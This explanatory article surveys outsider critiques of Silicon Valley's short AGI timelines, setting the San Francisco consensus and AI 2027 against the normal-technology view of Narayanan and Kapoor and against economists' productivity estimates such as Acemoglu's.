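# Outsider critiques of short AGI timelines as Silicon Valley parochialism

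## What San Francisco expects from AI, and what the charge of parochialism says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Many of the people who build AI in San Francisco have short timelines, meaning they expect AGI within a few years. Economists, academic computer scientists, security analysts in Washington and commentators in Europe argue that this expectation comes more from the city, its industry and its money than from the evidence. This charge of parochialism implies that insiders would doubt short timelines if they lived and worked elsewhere.

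Insiders are the employees of companies that build frontier systems (the most capable AI systems in existence, released or not) and the researchers, investors and writers around those companies. Outsiders are critics who don't belong to that group, though they may well live in California.

People often use related terms in place of AGI. Superintelligence is a stronger idea, and Fortune (2025) quotes two very different definitions of it. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as intelligence that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", while Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, says it must exceed the sum of all humans. Transformative AI, a term popular with economists, means AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but faster, whether or not it matches people at everything. This loose usage makes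 predictions hard to compare. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) collects three statements, each about something slightly different. In 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicted a system with all human cognitive capabilities in three to five years, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" in two to three.

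### The San Francisco consensus

In 2025, Eric Schmidt gave the belief its usual name, the San Francisco Consensus. That July, at the RAISE Summit in Paris, he described a group of people he works with, all in San Francisco, who had "all basically convinced themselves" that the entire world would change within two to six years, three on average. In *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*, Sadki also reports Schmidt's caveat that he called it a consensus because the people agree, "but it's not necessarily true that the consensus is true."

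Schmidt wrote the idea up that December in *The San Francisco Consensus*, an essay for a Stanford collection. He proposes that most people leading AI development share three premises: ever-larger models will keep driving rapid progress, the revolution is much closer than people used to think (many see superintelligence in two to five years), and the benefits will be unprecedented. He compares this view to the postwar Keynesian consensus and the Washington Consensus that followed, each of which mixed observable truth with ideological commitment. He also reminds Silicon Valley that it was too optimistic in the 2000s about the internet's social effects. He concedes that the view is widespread but not universal in the Valley, since some leading thinkers there doubt that large language models lead to AGI at all.

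Schmidt's dates have varied. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* reported that in December 2025 he put AI that learns on its own four years away. By March 2026, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2026), he was describing the San Francisco belief as a "superintelligence moment" within two to three years. He attributed this belief to "everyone in San Francisco", which he at once corrected to "everyone I know, anyway". His personal estimate has tended to be longer. RAISE Summit's *AI and the Genesis of a New Epoch*, the organisers' page for the Paris talk, puts it at about six years. Within a single year, Schmidt attached the consensus to a changed world, to self-improving AI and to superintelligence, so those who share it seem to agree more on how soon the change will come than on what it will be.

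### Three steps to a short timeline

The case for short AGI timelines is more carefully reasoned than its slogans. Its proponents expect capabilities to keep rising along present trends until AI takes over the research that produces better AI. They expect the resulting systems to transform the world soon afterwards.

Insiders point to two trends. The first is scaling laws, the observed regularity that models improve as developers add data, chips and electricity. The second comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that this length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Doubling every seven months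 multiplies the length by a little over three in a year, while doubling every four months multiplies it by eight. At the four-month rate, a system that can manage a day's work today could manage a working month's in about a year and a half. This projection assumes that the curve holds and that succeeding half the time at certain software tasks is representative of work in general, but the curve alone doesn't establish either assumption.

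The middle step is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does further research. Schmidt imagines a company with a thousand excellent AI researchers that switches on an AI research agent and makes as many copies as its electricity allows, perhaps a million. The copies need no housing or HR department, and because AI research has clear metrics, the company can check whether each attempt made the model better. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, described a more modest version on the Lawfare podcast. His "superhuman coder" is as good as the best human programmer, much faster and much cheaper, and he expects it to raise research productivity "by a significant amount".

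In March 2026 Schmidt still described self-improvement as "not happening yet". In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say the figures surprised even them. The public record is incomplete because Anthropic redacted part of the evidence, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Doubling the pace of research that people still lead is also well short of Schmidt's million agents. Still, METR's estimate is the most direct evidence on the middle step, and it shortened many insiders' timelines within days.

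For the last step, Williams describes an expectation of perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade, or economic growth faster than any on record, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. No trend line directly supports this expectation, which rests on an argument about what very capable systems could do once they exist. Much of the outside criticism is aimed at this step. A person can accept that AI will automate its own research and still expect hospitals to look much the same ten years later.

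### AI 2027

The best-known written version of the whole case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from April 2025 onwards. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, broke with it in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the scenario.

In the story, AI agents in mid-2025 are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. Late that year OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world and prioritises making its models good at helping with AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI assistants. Full automation of coding then leads to superintelligence during 2027. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down.

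Scott Alexander, a co-author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* how the scenario handles the time it takes to build factories and get regulatory approval. These delays hardly matter at first, because the early gains all happen inside data centres, on AI research. Superintelligence arrives in a world that is "otherwise unchanged", and the question of how quickly it can build factories comes up only afterwards. The argument depends heavily on this order, because if AI had to improve by way of the ordinary economy, that economy's delays would apply to it from the start.

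*AI 2027* admits that "much of this is guesswork". In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, while their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. The median falls later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, and much press coverage of the title missed this difference.

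Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. In January 2026 they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and put superintelligence at 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found measurable progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward, from late 2029 to mid-2028, his estimate of when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Using a later estimate from METR, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of the scenario. They now think an AI that could replace a company's entire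 research staff will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Not all these forecasts concern the same milestone, but a small expert team still moved from dates in the 2030s back to 2027 within ten months, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single date.

### Four claims inside the charge

Critics who call short timelines parochial rarely separate the things they might mean. There are at least four, and they need different evidence.

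One part of the charge concerns selection. People who already expect AGI move to San Francisco to work on it, and once there they mostly talk to one another. Schmidt comes close to admitting this when he says "everyone I know, anyway", and the Stanford collection's editors complain that debates about AI's future unfold "within communities of like-minded people". The best reporting on the circle comes from the journalist Jasmine Sun, who goes to its parties and conferences and interviews its researchers off the record. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (Qureshi, 2026) describes her finding of a "quiet consensus" that mass job displacement is coming within a few years. These people disagree about politics, and even about whether humans should stay in control, but they seem to agree on how fast AI will advance.

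Believers in short timelines also gain money and standing from the belief, since a company seen as on the verge of AGI can raise more capital and hire better people than one selling useful software. Sun names financial self-interest among researchers' motives, in some cases a wish to secure a stake before a "permanent underclass" forms, and she notes that the companies spent years using talk of risk to attract talent and investors. Her editors almost always ask whether claims about AI capabilities are just marketing. Her own interviews suggest otherwise. When she asked what an ordinary 17-year-old should do to prepare, nearly every researcher had no idea and called it a scary time, and they said so off the record, where their answers couldn't serve as marketing. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, is also hard to explain as marketing. The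 signatories report that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they ask the US government to support tools for slowing it down. This evidence doesn't rule out the subtler possibility that money and standing lead people to believe sincerely in short timelines.

Insiders' daily experience may also mislead them. They work in software, where AI has advanced fastest, and they see new systems before anyone else. Schmidt describes a programmer at a startup who writes a specification and a test, starts the system at seven in the evening and goes to bed. By four in the morning it has finished work that Schmidt estimates would once have taken ten Google programmers six months. He says programming came first because programmers build tools for themselves, the languages are small, and the objective is clear. He also thinks the belief in near superintelligence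 comes partly from programmers watching the "diminution of their own skill". The city adds to the effect. Oreskovic (2026), in *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles*, describes driverless cars weaving around cyclists and billboards that urge employers to "stop hiring humans". One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether working so close to the technology distorts insiders' judgment or lets them see earlier what is coming.

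The remaining claim is that insiders know too little about the institutions AI must pass through, such as courts, hospitals, ministries and the purchasing departments of large firms. People who have never waited for a licence will tend to leave licensing out of their forecasts. *AI 2027* does consider such obstacles, but it places most of them after superintelligence, and critics who know those institutions doubt that this is realistic. Schmidt's example of the internet supports these critics, because Silicon Valley misjudged what societies would do with the technology even though it correctly predicted that it would spread.

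The claims about selection and interest concern the people who believe in short timelines. If these claims are true, outsiders should give insiders' testimony less weight, but METR's measurements would not change. The claims about experience and institutions are about the world, and researchers can test them against evidence from other occupations and from the actual adoption of AI.

### The critics, and what they accept

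Each group of critics emphasizes a different part of the charge. Economists argue that even very capable AI may raise output slowly, because the steps that remain slow limit overall production. Some academic computer scientists doubt that current methods lead to AGI, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton hold that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread at the pace of human institutions, as electricity did. Washington security analysts object to building national strategy around a race to AGI, and Schmidt himself has since turned against the fixation on AGI. European commentators tend to see short timelines as American hype and worry about what Europe might buy or give up because of it.

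Few serious critics deny what AI can already do, and by December 2026 it would be hard to deny. This year AI systems have found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and helped settle two Millennium Prize problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Programmers give AI whole jobs and collect the results in the morning. Williams calls scepticism "responsible" only if it accepts all this and doesn't bet that deep learning is about to hit a wall. He leans towards this kind of scepticism himself, suspecting that self-improvement will be slower than insiders expect, superintelligence patchier and the transformation more gradual. He still thinks the "crazy AI people" have the direction right.

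## The normal-technology view of slow diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the fullest account of a gradual transformation. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, coincidentally two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, and readers have treated the two as rivals ever since. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. They disagree with the San Francisco AI community about what has to happen before a capability developed in a laboratory changes people's lives. Most of their reasons for expecting slow change would still hold if the labs' forecasts of technical progress came true.

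### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the theory of how innovations spread and split the path from a new AI method to a changed economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and then organisations, and sometimes whole legal systems, reorganise around what the products make possible. In slides for the World Bank that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives each stage an example, a way to measure it and a list of things that slow it down.

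| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the product helps its users | The gap between capability and reliability; the "last mile" of making a product useful |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
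| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Insiders would most dispute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that progress in AI methods is limited. The two point out that AI researchers herded away from neural networks, the technique behind every current system, for many decades. They suggest that a growing literature may make such herding worse, citing Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. But they add that their case would stand even if methods research went arbitrarily fast, because the slower stages come afterwards.

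Benchmark scores tend to understate how hard it is to turn a method into a product. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions, and its most important tasks, such as preparing a filing, have no answer key. A product also has to work nearly every time, not just once in a demonstration. Narayanan and Kapoor's best example compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which a better system could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data for the next version. This took over two decades, because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round. In ordinary offices, the obstacle is more often unwritten knowledge, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each sector, or even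 each firm.

Diffusion also depends on how much people use the technology. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most of them used it so lightly that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

Individual habits at least change predictably, while institutions may not change at all, as Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), written to clear up misreadings of their essay. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are plain to everyone.

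The delays also compound. Developers learn what to fix from the people who use their products, so slow adoption of one product delays the next. In *Lab vs. Life*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman contrasts this with *AI 2027*, where the lab can race ahead alone instead of waiting for the world to try out each advance before making the next.

### The sepsis tool and the survival of regression

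Narayanan and Kapoor think diffusion is slowest where mistakes hurt people. Their main example is a tool for warning doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the hospital records software company Epic. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The developers had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it scored well in testing partly by picking out patients whose doctors had already spotted the problem.

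This is good evidence that hospitals are right to be slow, but weaker evidence that smarter AI wouldn't help. A capable AI engineer checking the inputs might well have caught the mistake, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect auditing methods to improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor found similar caution when they compiled about 50 cases of institutions using statistical predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk of maltreatment. Most of these institutions relied on regression, a decades-old technique that weighs a modest number of hand-picked factors. Few used more complex machine-learning methods, and none used transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They conclude that diffusion lags decades behind invention in high-stakes areas. But part of that gap may exist because complex models hardly predict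 a person's future better than simple ones. If so, a court loses very little by sticking with regression, and its choice is not evidence of how fast it would adopt a tool that worked better.

### What electricity did to factories

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the history of electric power, particularly the work of the economic historian Paul David, to describe the stage in which organisations rebuild themselves. In the late 1980s, economists wondered why computers had done so little for measured productivity. David's *Computer and Dynamo* compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. He remarked that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". The productivity gains took nearly forty years to show after Edison opened his first central generating station.

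The reason lay in how factories used power. As Devine (1983) recounts in *From Shafts to Wires*, a steam engine or water wheel drove the machines through shafts and belts. At first many owners added electric motors to this system, each turning a section of shafting that drove a group of machines. This let them keep the old building and equipment, but they gained little.

The large gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) explains that without heavy overhead shafting, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could also line up the machines in the order the work moved and alter one department without shutting down the whole plant. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, workers could now set the pace instead of the steam engine, and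 firms had to change how they recruited, trained and paid them.

The gains were large when they came. For about three decades, American manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the capital and labour that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year on the same measure, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

David's line about 1900 makes the lag look simpler than it was. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay written on David's death, gives his figures for the turn of the century, when electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery and only 3% of homes had electric light. Dynamos were missing from the productivity statistics in 1900 largely because factories had barely begun to use them. The evidence from 1919 is stronger, because by then electricity supplied just over half of manufacturing's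 power and the surge in productivity had still not begun. So a firm could buy and use the new technology but gain little from it until the factory was redesigned.

But David and Wright also credit factors other than redesign. Electricity became much cheaper after 1914–17, once regional utilities with large central plants had largely escaped regulation by town governments. Many owners had steam-age plants that still worked and saw no profit in scrapping them. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. Industrial wages rose by 50 to 70% relative to prices within about a decade, and employers began to choose workers more carefully and keep them longer.

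Only some of this carries over to AI. A company can try AI by taking out a subscription, without writing off a factory, which removes one of the main causes of the original delay. But it still has to work out which jobs, checks and reporting lines make sense once AI does part of the work, and firms adopting electricity could learn such things only by experiment. David himself warned against taking the parallel too literally. The history gives good reason to expect a lag, but not to expect one of forty years.

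### Deployment without diffusion

One obvious objection is that AI is software, so nobody had to lay cables to give hundreds of millions of people ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are taking up AI faster than most technologies in history. It cites ChatGPT's reaching 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion", which depends on how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. They find the popular chart comparing ChatGPT's early growth with that of other services close to worthless. Instagram was of little use until a user's friends had joined, Spotify was initially invitation-only, and Netflix charged a subscription. Two months is also too short for the hard parts of diffusion to begin, and a year later ChatGPT had apparently only doubled its users.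 Widespread professional use can also mean less than it seems. The American Medical Association reported that most doctors used AI, but that figure included transcribing dictated notes, and the share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had gone from 11% to 12% in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most striking figure concerns "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI added them to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. The example therefore also helps the other side, because people used the models once OpenAI removed a menu, without needing years to change their habits. Some diffusion lags come from bad product design, which a software company can fix very quickly.

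Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They think it has made diffusion *feel* much faster, because people now have to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear of it, whereas home computers were once so expensive that people didn't face that decision for years. This distinction between actual and perceived speed seems right, and it rebuts most arguments based on user counts.

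### Why a smarter system would still have to wait

A better objection is that an AI, unlike a dynamo, might be able to redesign a factory. Newman, arguing on behalf of people with short timelines, says that firms had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies, but a sufficiently capable AI could adapt to existing jobs. It might also spread through start-ups and lightly regulated countries that outcompete more cautious rivals, much as Uber spread by ignoring taxi laws.

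Narayanan and Kapoor argue against the idea of a self-adapting AI because many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They distinguish capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Even when a developer raises a system's capability, its power still depends on what other people let it do. In medical research, for example, an AI may come up with excellent hypotheses, but however intelligent it is, it can replace the researcher only if society lets it run large experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that society shouldn't and won't allow this.

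They also argue that AI enters workplaces that earlier technology has already sped up, so the tasks it does well are often not the ones that slow the work down. In law and science, some of the gains may go into an arms race in which everyone produces more but society is no better off. Radiology shows how wrong a forecast based only on capability can be. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan's slides show radiology projected to grow for decades, and he says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists beat AI at any identified capability. He suspects that jobs are more than bundles of tasks, and he thinks specialists in a field know more than AI experts about what AI can do for it.

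Persuasion is one capability that could in principle give an AI power directly, because an AI that could talk regulators and voters into anything would face no outside limits. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. They think people are already close to the best possible performance in both.

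Some insiders believe the opposite. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a dinner at which someone from an AI lab asked her, with evident pity, why she bothers with clinical-trial policy. She said that trials and regulation would hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI. She added that housing has become more expensive despite decades of better building technology, because it depends on political will. He replied that AGI would soon be "hyperpersuasive" and that AI already beat professional debaters on several benchmarks. Teslo notes that she isn't saying most people in San Francisco's tech scene think this way, but the exchange is a clear example of what critics mean by parochialism. Winning a debate on a benchmark is some evidence of persuasive skill, but it doesn't show that AI could get a town to approve a block of flats that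 its residents don't want.

The point about start-ups is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that existing law, liability, new regulation and customers' preferences will hold back reckless adopters. This is convincing for hospitals but less so for a software firm, which needs few licences and can organise itself around AI from its first day. They expect the effects to arrive at different times in different sectors, so a few fast industries wouldn't contradict their view. But the more of the economy resembles software, the less accurate their forecast of decades will be.

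### AI that matters before it spreads

The four stages fit AI research worst, because the inventor, the manufacturer and the first customer are the same company. A lab can use a new system in its own research the day it exists, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, who replied to the essay on behalf of the *AI 2027* team, was surprised by how little the essay included about recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they don't expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because a better design doesn't overcome the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems. They also thought, in September 2025, that the field was nowhere near achieving recursive self-improvement.

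In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does come to improve itself. That footnote has become more important since METR published its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. The estimate weakens the supporting claim that self-improvement is remote, though it doesn't refute the thesis itself, which concerns the world outside the lab. The argument now depends more heavily on whether the limits outside the lab will hold against much more capable systems.

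AI can also cause harm before it is widely adopted. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted the slow-diffusion argument for jobs, since unemployment was below 5% and employment was rising even in occupations that had looked vulnerable. He rejected it for risk, arguing that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee and that this justifies extraordinary government intervention. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay. They agreed that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case against emergency controls rests instead on the claim that society can build enough resilience to cope, meaning many defences spread across society rather than a single attempt to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation.

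The argument from slow diffusion is about jobs and growth, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't offer it as a reason to relax about security. The thousands of software vulnerabilities that AI systems found in 2026 mattered immediately, without any company having to reorganise first.

### What "normal" means, and why AGI is no milestone

The title has caused much confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity in the essay's second sentence, and they stress in the guide that normal technologies can have effects that are not mundane or predictable. AI companions and cases of "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted did not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They also complain that their view could seem sceptical only in "the Silicon Valley bubble", since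 their expectations for AI's effect on work are more aggressive than those of many economists who study the subject.

Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite evidence on predictability is a forecast of the years to 2026 that Kokotajlo, who belongs to the opposing camp, wrote in 2021. They call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate. His predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong even about the direction of change, as he conceded to one of them in a podcast. One forecaster's record is limited evidence, but it is what we would expect if insiders understood AI well and institutions badly.

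"Normal" doesn't mean that progress is about to stall, either. Many readers warmed to the essay after GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor told them they had probably misunderstood it. Neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to the view. This is consistent, but it makes the thesis hard to test. The two admit that many readers find it almost tautological, and they decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045 because they think people's choices will shape it too much. They did make a prediction that can be checked soon, telling the *AI 2027* team that they expected the world of 2027 to be pretty much like that of 2025.

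*AGI is not a milestone*, published in May 2025 when some commentators were calling OpenAI's o3 model a kind of AGI, applies the same reasoning to AGI. It argues that the Manhattan Project had a real milestone because a nuclear explosion was unmistakable and had immediate effects, whereas AGI would have neither property. If reasonable people can disagree about whether the same model is AGI, the paper argues, then reaching AGI can't be the momentous event that the companies describe.

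Narayanan and Kapoor trace the problem to how AGI is defined. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Such systems would certainly matter, but nobody can test for them in a lab, because meeting the definition depends on how much of that work firms and governments have let AI do. The list of economically valuable work also keeps changing, because people move on to new tasks as automation makes the old ones cheap. Definitions that depend on whether a system truly understands or reasons require people to inspect its internals, which they can't do reliably. Definitions based on exam scores are easy to apply but give a business almost no useful information. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's announcement of it would give nobody else a reason to act. If they are right,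 short timelines are precise forecasts of an event with little immediate effect.

The one exception Narayanan and Kapoor allow is self-improvement, which could have some sudden effects even if wider diffusion stayed slow. They want early-warning systems for it. But AGI could arrive well before self-improvement or well after it, so in their view people counting down to AGI are watching for the wrong thing.

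### STABL and the two-by-two chart

By November 2026 a new non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), had adopted the position as its programme. Its third founder is Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and lead author of a California report that shaped American law on frontier AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) explain the lab's outlook with a two-by-two chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI and its effects.

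They describe people who take only AI's potential seriously as holding a view called "technological determinism", in which superintelligence will transform society by removing the bottlenecks. They say that many AI chief executives express this view, for example by predicting a century's worth of progress within a few years. They also include some of the industry's strongest critics, because people who see slowing AI capabilities as the main way to keep society safe also assume that capabilities determine everything.

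This charge is sharper than parochialism. It identifies a mistake about how societies change, so it doesn't have to explain that mistake by anyone's friends or shareholdings. A chief executive and an activist on different continents can both make it. The charge may be too sweeping, though, because *AI 2027* does consider the delays from factories and permits. It concludes that superintelligence would get through them quickly, which may well be wrong but is a different failing from ignoring them.

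The opposite camp treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues say this camp is good at spotting bottlenecks, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes an end in itself, as in the resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. STABL is meant to take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously. If a determinist says superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, a defender of the status quo answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, then ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently.

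In April 2025, the original essay barely mentioned self-improvement. Measuring progress towards it is now the first item on STABL's research agenda, although STABL's founders think AI agents still can't carry out open-ended research. The essay treated bottlenecks mainly as a reason to expect that society would have time to adapt. STABL now also treats them as problems to fix, and if it succeeds, diffusion will speed up and its founders' prediction that diffusion will take decades will look less likely.

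Some critics think this programme concedes far too much to the industry. In a November 2026 talk published as *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education technology writer Audrey Watters notes that Narayanan and Kapoor earlier wrote *AI Snake Oil* and asks what changed. She argues that calling AI normal places it in a familiar story in which technology moves inevitably towards progress and the public's job is to get used to it. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied industrial automation in post-war America and argued that engineers work to satisfy the owners and government agencies that pay for their research, however neutral they claim to be. Watters concludes that people can refuse.

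Watters is wrong that AI still doesn't work as advertised. It settled famous problems in mathematics the same year she said so. She also reads more inevitability into the word "normal" than Narayanan and Kapoor intend, since they explicitly reject technological determinism and Narayanan tells audiences to worry about unchecked capitalism. But she identifies a weakness in STABL's programme when she asks about power. Some of what Kapoor and colleagues call bottlenecks are simply delays, such as an approval process that nobody has updated in decades. Others, such as a professional rule or a union contract, are ways for people to say no. Anyone who sets out to clear bottlenecks has to decide which kind each one is.

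## Economists on why very capable AI may raise output slowly

Many economists would expect slow growth even if every firm adopted AI tomorrow. They think technologists wrongly assume that a better tool will make the economy correspondingly bigger, and their favourite counterexample is the computer. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, points out that a desktop machine now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet its user isn't 100 million times more productive. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1870, and electrification, antibiotics, transistors and the internet did not visibly change that long-run rate.

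Jones calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's argument agrees that capabilities will keep growing fast but expects little extra economic growth for ten or twenty years. He also allows that the economy may have needed every one of the earlier inventions just to keep growing at 2%, in which case AI might be the next one that stops growth from falling.

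### Acemoglu's 0.66%

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, published the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity that year in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI". He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving in those tasks. If AI cut costs by a fifth in tasks that make up a tenth of GDP, productivity across the economy would rise by about 2%.

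Acemoglu started from an estimate that tasks worth 20% of GDP were exposed to AI, which roughly means that a language model could halve the time people spend on them. He took it that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those tasks, which leaves 4.6% of GDP. Early studies of call-centre workers and of people doing writing tasks suggested an average saving of 27% on labour costs. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the value involved, so the gain over ten years comes to

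0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66%, which is about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Other researchers have put very different numbers into the same formula. An online calculator, MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, shows Acemoglu's inputs beside those of the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whose estimate is ten times his. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reaches a still larger figure by projecting the results of experiments with consulting, data analysis and management tasks forward to better models.

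| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 19.9% |
| Share of that worth automating | 23% | 50% | left out |
| Average saving or productivity gain | 27% | 40% | 175.1% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 19.9% |

The 19.9% figure is so high largely because it omits Acemoglu's 23%. Including it lowers the figure to 4.6%. The 175.1% is also a poor measure of cost savings, which cannot exceed 100%. A worker who produces 175% more costs about 64% less per unit of work.

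That ceiling also helps in judging Acemoglu's estimate. Even if AI did the affected tasks for free, his other inputs would give a gain of only 2.5%. AI systems in 2026 save far more than 27% on many software tasks, but updating that input alone can't make the estimate large, whereas updating the two shares can. The exposure ratings describe what GPT-4 and the software around it could do, long before agents could finish a programmer's day of work unattended. So 0.66% is a reasonable estimate of the gain from 2023's AI, but a poor guide to what AI will have added by 2034.

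*Contra Acemoglu on AI* mainly criticizes Acemoglu for claiming to cover AI's whole effect on the economy while setting aside the most important ways AI could affect it. Research is the obvious candidate, because cheaper office work raises output once, whereas AI that speeds up invention could raise it again every year. Aghion and Bunel similarly caution that the gains they estimate will probably be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

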